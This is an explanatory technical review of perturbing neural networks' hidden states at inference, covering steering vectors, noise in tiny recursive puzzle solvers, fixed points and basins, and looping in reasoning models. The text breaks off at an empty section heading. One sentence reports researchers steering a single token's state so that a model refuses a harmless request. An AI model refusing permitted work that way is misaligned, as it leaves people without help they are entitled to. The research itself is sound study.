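# Perturbing a model's hidden states at inference to escape wrong answers, and judging the result without an answer key

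## What it means to perturb a model's internals

A neural network computes its output through a series of intermediate vectors, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers call the vector at one layer and one position a hidden state, or an activation. Training sets the model's weights, the weights and the input determine every hidden state, and the hidden states determine the output. Perturbing a model's internals means shifting or replacing a hidden state while the model is running. The model then computes the remaining steps from the changed value, using the same weights.

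Much of the early work on perturbing hidden states aimed to change the tone or topic of a language model's text. A later use, which is harder to judge, is to move a model off a wrong answer it would otherwise keep giving. Evidence for this use comes from large language models and from recursive reasoners, which are small networks that solve a puzzle by applying the same update to their hidden state many times. These two kinds of model handle their hidden states so differently that success with one is weak evidence about the other.

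### Hidden states in a language model

A language model converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector and sends the vector through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the vector's path as a "residual stream", in which every layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Because layers add to the stream, anything an experimenter adds at layer 10 stays in the sum, and each later layer computes from the altered total. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

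Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the steps. The layer computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from one run to the next, so the model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

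Keys and values are linear projections of hidden states (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026), so an edit to one token's hidden state changes the key and value the model computes from it. These stay in the key-value cache, where every later token can attend to them, so a single edit can keep affecting later tokens long after the code that made it has stopped. But an edit to the last hidden state, after the final attention step, never enters the cache and can affect later text only by changing which token the model outputs.

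### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which fills in a whole puzzle grid at once and then revises it, rather than producing text. The network has two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model has. It solved 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing.

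The model keeps two hidden states. The answer state, y, is the one that an output layer decodes into a grid. The reasoning state, z, holds working material and never gets decoded. With x for the encoded puzzle and f for the network, the updates are:

```
z ← f(x + y + z)     six times
y ← f(y + z)         once
```

The model repeats this cycle three times in each "supervision step" and runs sixteen supervision steps per puzzle, for a total of 336 applications of the same small network. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell to 71.9% when the model carried a single state, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributed to one vector having to store both the current solution and the reasoning. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, have since made a single state work, with accuracy 3.8 points above their own run of the two-state model. Some components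 of their state change quickly and others slowly, and only the slow ones reach the output. The benefit may therefore come from shielding a slow part from a fast part, and using two separate vectors is one way to do that.

A second small output layer, the halting head, computes a halting score from the answer state. Training raises this score when the decoded grid exactly matches the known correct solution and lowers it otherwise. During training, the score determines when to move on to another puzzle. At test time, the standard procedure does not use the score and runs all sixteen steps.

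The process is deterministic, so the same puzzle and starting vectors always give the same grid, and a trajectory that has entered the wrong basin (a region from which repeated updates lead to the same end state) has no built-in way out. An edit also behaves quite differently in the recursion than in a language model's cache. Illouz (2026) points out in *Resample the Answer* that a changed z enters one update before the network recomputes it, whereas a changed y enters all seven updates of the next cycle.

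### The form of an edit

Almost every method in this field fits one line:

h' = h + v

Here h is the hidden state the model computed, v is the change, and h' is the state the model continues from. The methods differ in where v comes from.

For random noise, v = σε, where ε is drawn fresh from a Gaussian distribution and σ sets the scale. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) adds such noise to z at every supervision step. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds it to the last hidden state of a language model's first run, with a scale that then decays.

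A steering vector, v = αd, is a direction d multiplied by a strength α and added to a model's hidden states to push its behaviour one way. The direction is the same for every question. To find d in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on the words "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at one layer, and take the difference.

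To make an optimised edit, the experimenter picks a quantity to increase, such as a score for the answer, and follows its gradient to search for a v that raises it. The search can be rerun for each question, in which case v depends on h. It can also be combined with noise. One procedure that Sghaier and colleagues tried repeatedly moves the state a small step in the direction that raises the halting score, adding random noise at each step. Replacing the state outright also fits the formula, with v equal to the new vector minus the old one.

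The first perturbations were directed edits. Turner and colleagues trace these to the Plug and Play Language Model (2020), which used a separate classifier to push activations towards a chosen attribute, and to 2022 work that ran gradient descent for each new steering vector. Their 2023 method, Activation Addition, needed only two prompts and no optimisation. Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised the share of its continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

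Inference-time intervention, from the same year, addresses wrong answers more directly. Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier on LLaMA-7B's activations was about 40 percentage points better than the model's own output at telling true answers from false ones. They shifted the activations of at most a few dozen of the model's attention heads in the direction associated with true answers. In a related model, Alpaca, this method raised the share of truthful answers on a test of common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%, but made the answers less helpful.

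In 2024 *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* dropped the target behavior and instead searched for vectors at an early layer that change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. One vector, learned from a single arithmetic prompt, raised a small model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%. By 2026 steering was established enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) surveyed it as a safety use of interpretability, alongside knowledge editing and monitoring.

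### Place, timing and size

Anyone designing an edit must choose which state to change. Turner and colleagues add their vector to the whole residual stream at one layer. Li and colleagues edit individual attention heads to avoid changing unrelated ones. In the Tiny Recursive Model, the choice is between y and z.

Methods also differ in when they perturb the model and for how long. Li and colleagues repeat the shift at every new token until the answer is complete, while Activation Addition changes only some positions and relies on attention to carry the effect to the rest. Sghaier and colleagues compared timings directly in recursive reasoners, and their results suggest that the early steps determine most of the outcome. With 25 noisy runs per puzzle and the halting score used to pick the answer, they reached 91.8% on a set of pencil puzzles when they added noise at every step, 89.6% when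 they added it only to the starting state, and 85.6% when they added it only in the second half of the run.

Perturbation sizes are hard to compare across papers because the units differ. Li and colleagues use standard deviations of the activations along their direction, while Turner and colleagues use multiples of a raw difference vector. The Tiny Recursive Model has a natural scale because its network outputs a vector of fixed length, √512 or about 22.6, at each position. Gaussian noise of scale σ has a length of about σ√512 and, in 512 dimensions, is almost at right angles to the state, so it turns the state by roughly arctan σ. Illouz gives this angle as 16.7° for σ = 0.3 and 56.3° for σ = 1.5, where the noise is longer than the state.

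In language models, a perturbation's direction appears to matter much more than its size alone. The 2024 work on unsupervised vectors reports that learned vectors produced fluent, different text at intermediate sizes, between those that had no effect and those that produced gibberish. Random vectors of the same size mostly reworded the original reply, if they changed anything. This was the author's impression from experiments, not a systematic measurement, though Turner and colleagues had noticed the same thing. This is a reason to be cautious about any plan to shift a language model's answer with noise.

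### Gate, perturbation, selector

A complete method needs a gate and a selector as well as an edit to a hidden state. The gate is the rule that determines, without labels, which questions get an intervention. The selector is the rule for picking one answer when there are several rollouts (complete runs of the model on the same question).

Illouz's method for the Tiny Recursive Model has a gate, a perturbation and a selector. The model first runs as usual, and the gate accepts its grid if the halting score is zero or above. Otherwise the model starts again from its initial states, except that the method perturbs the answer state by putting a random vector of the usual starting length in every cell that the puzzle leaves open. The search ends at the first retry that scores zero or above. If none does within the budget, the selector returns the grid with the highest score seen. The halting head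 serves as both gate and selector, so its mistakes affect both the decision to retry and the choice of grid.

Many methods omit the gate, the selector or both. Sghaier and colleagues use no gate. They run up to 100 noisy rollouts on every puzzle, including those the model solves unaided, and then use the halting score to choose among them. Inference-time intervention has neither a gate nor a selector, since it applies the same shift to every question and returns a single answer. A gate protects right answers on the questions it skips, which an ungated method would put at risk.

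### How it differs from sampling, prompting and fine-tuning

Raising the temperature, the usual way to get varied answers from a language model, flattens the probabilities over the next token so that unlikely tokens come up more often. It acts after the model has computed its last hidden state. The chosen token then goes back in as input, so later hidden states change, but only through the text. The Tiny Recursive Model has no such loop from output to input. When Sghaier and colleagues sampled its grids cell by cell 100 times, the share of pencil puzzles with at least one correct grid rose from 81.2% to 81.5%. Adding noise to the hidden state raised the share to 96.0%. This difference depends on the missing loop, so it can't be assumed to hold for language models, where sampling at the output is a strong alternative.

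Rewording the prompt also changes hidden states, but only to states that some text can produce. Turner and colleagues conjecture that direct edits can go beyond these. Their example is prose that is both eloquent and mathematical, which a model may be able to write even though no prompt elicits it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and so affects the response to every later input. Editing hidden states leaves the weights unchanged. The edit's effects can stay in the cache for the rest of the current text, but a new question with an empty cache and no v added gets the original model's response. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and is easy to combine with prompting.

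### What "training-free" covers

Papers often describe these methods as training-free, or as needing no retraining, meaning that they don't update the model's weights. This is usually true, but the methods may still rely on labelled answers to varying degrees.

Inference-time intervention relies heavily on labelled data. Li and colleagues computed their directions from 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, and chose the strength and the number of attention heads by trying out values. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, Jiang, So and colleagues (2025) also freeze the language model, but they edit its activations with a small function trained on activations from desirable and undesirable answers.

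The use of labels is easier to miss with the recursive reasoners. The halting head learned from reference answers during the original training, so a method that selects by halting score uses labels indirectly. Labels can also influence the choice of noise scale. Sghaier and colleagues use 0.2 on pencil puzzles, 0.3 on Sudoku-Extreme and 1.0 on mazes. When Illouz reran their method on a separately trained copy of the model, a scale of 0.2 scored 2.7 points below a scale of 1.5 on the pencil puzzles, but Illouz acknowledges that the choice of 1.5 relied on labels from the same puzzles used in the comparison. Illouz's own method has no noise scale to tune, but Illouz still used labels in deciding to resample y and to check which cells of each puzzle type count as given.

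None of this is improper, but "training-free" means only that the method leaves the model's weights unchanged. Someone with a new task and no answer key may be unable to repeat the steps that made the method work.

### Counting what changed

A rescue is a wrong answer that the intervention turns into a right one, and a regression is a right answer that it turns into a wrong one. The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. In Illouz's rerun on 1,000 Sudokus, the unperturbed model solved 859, and a single noisy rollout per puzzle solved 877 on average, a net gain of 18. The noise lost 29 puzzles that the unperturbed model had solved, so it must have rescued about 47.

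Papers on methods with many rollouts often report pass@K, the share of questions on which at least one of K rollouts is correct. This measures whether the perturbation can produce a correct answer, but a user receives only one answer, which the selector has to pick. On Maze-Hard, a set of 1,000 large mazes, Sghaier and colleagues report a pass@100 of 95.7%, but picking the rollout with the highest halting score gave 84.5%, barely above the unperturbed model's 83.8%.

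Computing pass@K requires either reference answers or a checker, a procedure that tests an answer against the rules of the task without knowing the solution. The two methods can give different results. Maze-Hard stores only one shortest path per maze, so comparison with the reference answer marks other, equally short paths wrong. When Sghaier and colleagues accepted any valid shortest path, the unperturbed model's score rose from 83.8% to 90.8%, and pass@100 rose from 95.7% to 98.0%. Much of the apparent failure was therefore due to the incomplete answer key, and correcting for it left less room for any perturbation to help.

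## Why a model returns to the same wrong answer

A deterministic model run again on the same input repeats any mistake. It is harder to explain why a model returns to a wrong answer after a change, such as extra computation, a small push to the hidden state or an error message. For recursive reasoners, the explanation comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of applying one rule over and over. Researchers also apply its terms to language models, where they fit less well.

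### Fixed points, stability and basins

A fixed point of an update rule is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Take a rule that acts on a single number:

x ← tanh(2x)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Repeatedly replacing x with tanh(2x) gives an update rule with three fixed points: 0, about +0.96 and about −0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so each update roughly doubles a small deviation, which makes 0 unstable. The slope at the other two points is about 0.17, so each update removes about five-sixths of a small deviation, and both points are stable. Every positive starting value converges to +0.96 and every negative one to −0.96. These two sets of starting values are the basins, with 0 as their boundary.

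Suppose +0.96 decodes to the right answer and −0.96 to a wrong one. Once a run has reached −0.96, more updates change nothing. A push to −0.5 doesn't help, because the next updates take the value back to −0.76, −0.91 and −0.95. Only a push past 0 changes the final answer. If the push comes from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, it has to be at least 1.9 standard deviations in the positive direction, which happens about 2.8% of the time. With 100 independent pushes, each starting from −0.96, the chance that at least one crosses 0 is 1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 94%.

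Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 cuts that 94% to about 0.6%, so many pushes do not make up for each one being too small. The same noise would also move a run from the right answer at +0.96 to the wrong one at −0.96 as often as it does the reverse, and after 100 pushes someone still has to work out which end state is correct.

Unstable points can slow a run down. A run that starts at 0.001 needs ten updates to get past 0.5 because it starts so close to the balance point. The state of a recursive reasoner has tens of thousands of components, and a fixed point there can be stable in some directions and unstable in others, which makes it a saddle point. Runs approach a saddle point along the stable directions, slow down near it, and eventually leave along an unstable one.

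### Wrong answers that are stable

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recursive reasoner with 27 million parameters, has fixed points that decode to wrong answers. By default, it updates its hidden state in 16 rounds, called segments, and it solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model is a simplified variant of it.

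Ren and Liu recorded the hidden state after every segment and plotted its path along the two directions in which the states varied most. Judging the plots by eye, they distinguished four types of trajectory:

- **Trivial success:** the model finds the solution within the first few segments.
- **Non-trivial success:** the state lingers around one point for many segments, then leaps away and almost immediately reaches the solution.
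- **Trivial failure:** the state wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
- **Non-trivial failure:** the state settles at a fixed point, but the grid it decodes to is wrong.

To find out why some runs lingered, they took a puzzle of the second type and started the model from many points on the plotted plane. Two points attracted the state, one correct and one wrong, and a clear boundary separated their regions. Runs that started on the correct side reached the solution in one or two segments, while those that started on the wrong side stayed near the wrong point for a long and variable time, sometimes for the whole run. This matches the tanh example, except that the map has far more dimensions and some runs eventually leave the wrong region without help.

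Ren and Liu also suggest why the state stays at false points. They counted rule violations in the decoded grid, meaning extra copies of a digit in any row, column or box. The false point sat at a shallow local minimum of this count. Along the straight line from it to the solution, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. The measurement comes from a slice around one pair of points, and they warn that it is premature to conclude that the model is minimising this count.

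Correct answers can also be unstable. The model's training method relies on a correct solution being a fixed point, but when Ren and Liu gave the model nearly complete Sudokus, it stayed at the solution only about 75% of the time. It sometimes failed a puzzle with a single empty cell. Training on a mixture of hard and partly solved puzzles removed this fault and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to 59.9%.

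### Getting out without touching the hidden state

The obvious remedy for a false fixed point is to push the hidden state directly. Ren and Liu tried this and report that arbitrary pushes usually made the state incoherent. Some pushes led the model to solve puzzles it had failed before, but Ren and Liu found no way to achieve this consistently. Sghaier and colleagues later had more success with noise on the Tiny Recursive Model, so the negative result does not extend to all recursive reasoners.

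Ren and Liu changed the puzzle or the model instead of altering the hidden state directly. Their first method, input perturbation, renames the digits of a Sudoku, such as by swapping every 3 and 7. The renamed puzzle is logically identical, but the model processes the digits as unrelated symbols, so its hidden state takes a different path. Reversing the renaming after the run gives an answer to the original puzzle. Their second method runs the same puzzle through ten versions of the model saved during the later half of training. With both methods, they discard runs that the model's halting mechanism never stopped and take a majority vote among the rest.

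Using nine renamed versions of each puzzle raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 73.2%, while using the ten saved versions of the model instead raised it to 64.2%. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 85.4%, and adding the mixed training data brought it to 96.9%. Renaming needs no new training, but the second method requires saved earlier versions of the model.

These gains show that the model could solve many of the puzzles it failed, and that the failure depended on an arbitrary choice of symbols. They are weaker evidence that the model gets stuck at stable false points, since voting over varied attempts would also help a model whose runs wandered without settling. The maze results support this caution. On Maze-Hard, exchanging the start and end of the maze raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 76.7%, while the saved versions raised it to 92.1%. Ren and Liu found false fixed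 points in mazes too, but they attribute most of the failures there to the model's inability to stay at a solution after reaching it.

### Stuck, or not finished

A run that has produced a wrong grid after 16 steps may not have settled. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the Tiny Recursive Model for 512 steps on 1,000 of the hardest puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. One version uses attention, and the other replaces it with a simpler layer that mixes information across cells. The attention version had solved 59.2% of the puzzles by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512, while the other version went from 74.4% to 91.9%. Both versions eventually solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles they had wrong at step 16, without any perturbation.

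In the attention version, solved runs nearly stopped moving, while unsolved ones were still changing strongly at step 512. In Ren and Liu's terms, the typical persistent failure here is a wandering run rather than a state at rest. Krishna and colleagues also measured whether a small displacement along a run's direction of travel grows or shrinks in one step, the counterpart of the slope in the tanh example. At step 512, the displacement was multiplied by a median factor of 0.25 for puzzles solved early, 0.31 for those solved late and 2.09 for those never solved.

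In the attention version, if a run was still computing, a displacement of one ten-thousandth of the state's length grew until it was as large as the state itself, even in a random direction. If the run had solved its puzzle, the same displacement faded within 16 steps, even in the direction of fastest initial growth. In the version without attention, a displacement in that direction lasted longer. A tiny displacement is therefore enough to change the course of an unfinished run, though not necessarily towards the solution. Extra rollouts also add computation, since 25 rollouts of 16 steps take as many steps as a single run of 400. Showing that the noise itself helps therefore requires a comparison with an unperturbed run of the same total length.

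In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) suggest how a run can linger near a wrong answer and still eventually escape. They varied the starting state of several recursive models on a single problem and recorded how long each run took to converge. On hard problems, a tiny change in the starting state could lengthen the run by orders of magnitude. The slow runs passed close to saddle points, which decoded to nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ended in a dead end. A run near such a point can look trapped if the experimenter stops it at step 16.

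Training appears to determine whether a wrong answer is a stable fixed point or only a saddle. Lai and colleagues followed a small looped model as it learned to solve systems of eight equations in modular arithmetic. Early in training, the model had many stable end states, most of them wrong, and each run went smoothly to the nearest one. About 150,000 training steps in, the wrong end states became saddles, and accuracy rose abruptly. Runs still slowed near those wrong answers but then moved on.

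Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, produced a similar change deliberately. Their model feeds its own predicted grid back in as an input. With the usual training, it saw only predictions made in one pass from a partly noised solution, and at test time it settled on wrong grids with growing confidence. How far a run had settled did not indicate whether its answer was right. Training on predictions from the model's own multi-step runs raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 32.6% to 99.2%, and settling became a nearly perfect sign of a correct answer. Stable wrong answers therefore come partly from training, and a perturbation at inference may compensate for a fault that better training would remove.

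### How a language model absorbs a push

The later layers of an ordinary language model can shrink the effect of an edit to an earlier hidden state, even though the model has no repeated update that could bring the state back. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers change the residual stream at an early layer, run the rest of the model, and measure how far the state near the end has moved from its unedited value. Small changes to states that arise from ordinary text have little effect, and researchers call this flat stretch of the response an activation plateau. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the edit from the measurement.

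Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the surroundings of these states in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They took a hidden state h and traced a circle through it, so that the direction changed while the length stayed the same:

h(θ) = |h| (ĥ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here ĥ is the direction of h, u is a direction at right angles to it, and θ is the angle of the turn. They passed the points of the circle through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. The output moves slowly where the layers squeeze neighbouring states together and quickly where the layers spread them apart.

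States from real text lay in slow regions. Along random directions, movement was fastest about 90° away on either side. When the circle passed through two states from real text, it usually crossed a fast stretch between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier. Artificial states with the same mean and covariance generally had no barrier between them. These artificial states also changed length abnormally at first, then behaved more like natural ones in later layers. The researchers interpret this as the model moving them back towards natural regions. In some of these experiments, they removed all the preceding text except a start token, so the results partly reflect how layers work without their usual context.

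If this picture is right, most small random perturbations should have little effect on a language model's output. Even Gaussian noise with the same norm as the hidden state rotates the state by only about 45°, well short of the barrier. A directed edit can instead move the state toward a neighbouring region. This would explain why direction mattered so much more than size in the earlier steering experiments.

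The researchers tested the idea by steering English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On text from a source they had not used for tuning, 77.9% of next tokens were Chinese and 6.6% were non-Chinese, compared with 74.8% and 8.2% at the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it shows that the measured regions carry some information about where to steer. In another demonstration, moving the state at a single token into the region associated with refusals made a model refuse a harmless request. The researchers describe the work as largely exploratory, and neither test concerned wrong answers to reasoning problems.

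### Repeating a failed action

Language models also carry mistakes forward in their text. An agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools, is usually given each failed call and its error message before it tries again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. The study tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and created the failing calls by introducing typical errors into correct ones.

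The record of a failed call made the model more likely to repeat it. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. To separate the influence of the call from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. The call's presence in the text accounted for 83% of the effect. Making the error message more detailed or adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the increase.

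A follow-up, Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), limits this result considerably. It tested eight small models on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, and compared planted mistakes with moves the models were likely to make. Moves with a prior probability below 1% became more likely after the failure record, and the share the model would choose if it always took the most likely token rose from 0% to 22%. For moves with a prior probability above 30%, that share fell from 91% to 38%. The record thus pulls both kinds of move towards a middling probability. Usually the model has just made the mistake itself, and then the record helps but leaves a large chance that the model will repeat it.

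Deleting the record of failed attempts makes repetition worse if decoding is deterministic. When a 500-million-parameter model worked through 24 tool-use tasks, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure. Removing each failed attempt before the retry raised this to 80%, because the model was back in the context that had produced the error. Blocking the failed strings during decoding cut exact repeats to 8%, but the model completed no more tasks than before (42%). Gumaan did not test large models, which may copy less or respond more to the error message.

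### Reasoning models that loop

Language models that write long chains of reasoning before answering can get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of responses on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

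Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in what the model learned, and they describe two ways these errors cause it. In the first, the next useful step is hard to identify, while an easy but useless step, such as restating a fact, is always available. Suppose the training text takes the easy step with probability p and the useful one with probability 1 − p, but the model can't distinguish the useful step from n − 1 alternatives. Its best estimate gives each of the n candidates a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each candidate gets 0.14, so the easy step is the most likely at 0.3, even though the training text takes the useful step 70% of the time. At temperature zero, the model takes the easy step every time it returns to that point.

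The second way a model can get stuck doesn't require a hard step. The researchers trained a small model to search a graph with five equally good branches. It gave each branch a probability close to the correct 0.2, but the small errors persisted, and its first choice was the same 80% of the time on consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature zero, it kept going down the same branches and reached the goal in 44% of cases. Adding a little randomness raised this to about 99%.

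A small random disturbance is enough when several options are nearly tied and at least one is good. If the model cannot identify the useful step, randomness stops the repetition but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. In a graph task where the model lacked this knowledge, sampling at temperature 1 still produced paths 2.7 times as long as necessary, so the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

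Loops also become harder to leave because the more a model repeats a passage, the higher the probability it gives to repeating it again. In one example, though, the text alone did not force the loop. When the researchers gave the larger model what the small model had written just before its final loop, the larger model continued from there and made progress.

### How far the analogy goes

The term "basin" is literal for a recursive reasoner. The network repeatedly applies one map to a state of fixed size, so an experimenter can start it from many states and see where each run ends. A language model instead applies a series of different layers to each token, then continues with a longer input. In the regions that Finlayson and colleagues measured, a block of layers compresses nearby states, but the model doesn't return a state to these regions by applying one map repeatedly.

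Generated text comes closer to the original idea because, at temperature zero, a fixed rule extends the text, and a loop that grows more probable with each repetition behaves much like a stable end state. But most wrong answers from language models do not come from loops. A model may reach the same false conclusion through several differently worded routes, and repeated samples can agree on an error because the model's knowledge makes that error likely. Pushing the hidden state could help if a correct alternative is nearly as likely, but the presence of compressing regions does not show that such an alternative exists.

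Looped language models, which run the same block of layers several times for each token, are an intermediate case. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that these models can behave as if they are approaching a fixed point, and that explicitly training them to reach one makes convergence faster and cleaner. Lai and colleagues found that one looped architecture, Parcae, depends sensitively on its starting state on arithmetic puzzles. Experimenters can directly test whether a wrong answer in a looped model is a stable end state, a saddle or an unfinished computation.

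## Adding noise to small recursive puzzle solvers

The largest gains from perturbing hidden states come from the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver with a few million parameters. It trains on the same types of puzzle it is tested on. In this narrow setting, experimenters can restart the model thousands of times, check every answer, and change one part of the state while keeping the rest fixed.

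### Probabilistic TRM

Sghaier and colleagues first recorded the answer state and the halting score after every supervision step on pencil puzzles held out from training. As in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, some runs stayed in one region for many steps before jumping to the solution. The halting score and the grid's accuracy rose together at the jump. Before it, these runs looked just like failed ones, so some of the failed runs might also succeed if something pushed them out of the region they were in.

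Their method, Probabilistic TRM, makes the push random:

1. Start K rollouts of the same puzzle from the same initial states.
2. Before each supervision step, add fresh Gaussian noise of scale σ to the reasoning state z of every rollout.
3. Continue in this way for D supervision steps.
4. Compute the halting score of each rollout's final answer state and return the grid with the highest score.

With K = 100, D = 64 and σ = 0.3, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.28% to 98.75%. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of grid logic puzzles, accuracy across five puzzle types rose from 62.6% to 91.2%, but this test used only 49 puzzles. On 313 validation puzzles of the same types, the gain was smaller, from 81.2% to 94.6%. The researchers had used these validation puzzles to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

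The gain also depends heavily on the type of puzzle. On the validation set, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 96.9% on sudoku and from 57.7% to 74.4% on tapa, a shading puzzle. It rose by less than four percentage points on each of the other three types, where the model already solved more than 90%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract grid patterns, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 8.5%.

On one failed puzzle, for example, 92 of 100 noisy rollouts stayed in the basin of the wrong answer and 8 escaped to the right one. A batch of 5 rollouts included none of these escapes, and a batch of 25 included only one. If each rollout has an 8% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape is about 34% with 5 rollouts and 88% with 25.

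The noise continues after a rollout finds a solution, but it rarely changes that solution. Sghaier and colleagues tested this on N-Queens, where the task is to place queens on a board so that none attacks another. On 500 boards of 16×16, 98.2% of the rollouts that reached a valid solution kept exactly that solution through step 32.

A single noisy rollout scored 80.0% on the pencil-puzzle validation set, slightly below the unperturbed model's 81.2%. The noise corrects some wrong answers but introduces about as many new errors, so the improvement depends on having many different rollouts and a way to recognise the good ones.

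### Choosing by halting score

Accuracy on the validation puzzles depended on how the answer was chosen from the 100 rollouts run on each puzzle. A randomly chosen rollout was correct 80.0% of the time. Taking the most frequent answer gave 86.2%, and taking the answer with the highest halting score gave 94.6%. At least one rollout was correct on 96.0% of the puzzles, which is the most any selector could achieve.

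Voting fails when the right answer is in the minority, as in the puzzle with 8 escapes. N-Queens is even harder for voting because a board can have several solutions. Correct rollouts are split among these solutions, while many failed ones return the same unfilled board. On 16×16 boards with 20 rollouts, voting scored 43.1%, below the unperturbed model's 48.1%. Selecting by halting score raised accuracy to 75.5%.

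The halting score works so well here because it was trained to identify exactly correct grids. On the pencil puzzles, it ended near +6 for correct runs and near −6 for incorrect ones, or predicted probabilities of about 99.8% and 0.2%. But on Maze-Hard the vote scored 87.0% against the halting score's 84.5%, and it stayed ahead when the researchers accepted any shortest path. Their main result for mazes uses the vote, but someone without labels would not have known to switch selectors.

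Too much noise can also make the halting score less reliable for selecting a correct rollout, even when one exists. On Sudoku-Extreme with 25 rollouts, raising σ from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the accuracy of halting-score selection from 98.5% to 80.0%. The share of puzzles with at least one correct rollout stayed roughly flat, and voting stayed within four points of its best result.

The score can also end the search early. When Sghaier and colleagues ran rollouts one at a time and stopped at the first with a predicted probability above 0.9, they solved 94.9% of the validation puzzles with an average of 76 supervision steps instead of 1,600. Accuracy was 92.3% when they ran 50 rollouts at once and stopped the same way, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores highly early. Glass and colleagues describe a related selector by Dillon that takes the answer of whichever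 ensemble member halts first. It reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme.

### More noise or more time

On the pencil puzzles, the unperturbed model gained only a little from the same amount of computation. It solved 83.4% of the validation set in a single run of 1,600 steps, compared with 94.6% for 100 noisy rollouts of 16 steps each.

Probabilistic TRM's best-known result is a rise in accuracy from about 87% to nearly 99% on Sudoku-Extreme, but nearly all of that gain comes from the extra steps rather than the noise. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared Probabilistic TRM with a long unperturbed run on the same three trained copies of the model. They gave each method 6,400 steps per puzzle and used the halting score to choose an answer. Probabilistic TRM reached 98.3%, and the unperturbed run reached 98.1%.

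Illouz studied this more closely with a shared test harness in which only the perturbation varies. Like Illouz's own method, the harness uses the halting score to choose which puzzles to retry, when to stop and which grid to return. Each retry runs for 16 steps, starting either from where the failed run ended or from the initial states. It perturbs z, the answer state y, or neither.

Illouz trained one model on Sudoku-Extreme, which failed 141 of 1,000 test puzzles, and another on Pencil Puzzle Bench, which failed 96 of 308 validation puzzles. This table gives the share of those failures that each kind of retry had rescued after 16 attempts:

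| Change made in each retry | Sudoku, continuing | Sudoku, restarting | Pencil puzzles, continuing | Pencil puzzles, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Noise added to z at every step | 70.7% | 78.3% | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| z replaced once in the open cells | 74.2% | 78.5% | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| y replaced once in the open cells | 88.7% | 87.7% | 34.4% | 39.9% |

Restarting a failed run without changing anything repeats it exactly, so it fails again. Continuing the failed Sudoku runs without changing anything solved 74% of them, so most were only unfinished. At most 26% can have been trapped in a wrong basin, compared with up to 84% of the pencil-puzzle failures. Adding noise to z during a continued run made no clear difference on either benchmark.

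### Where the wrong answer sits

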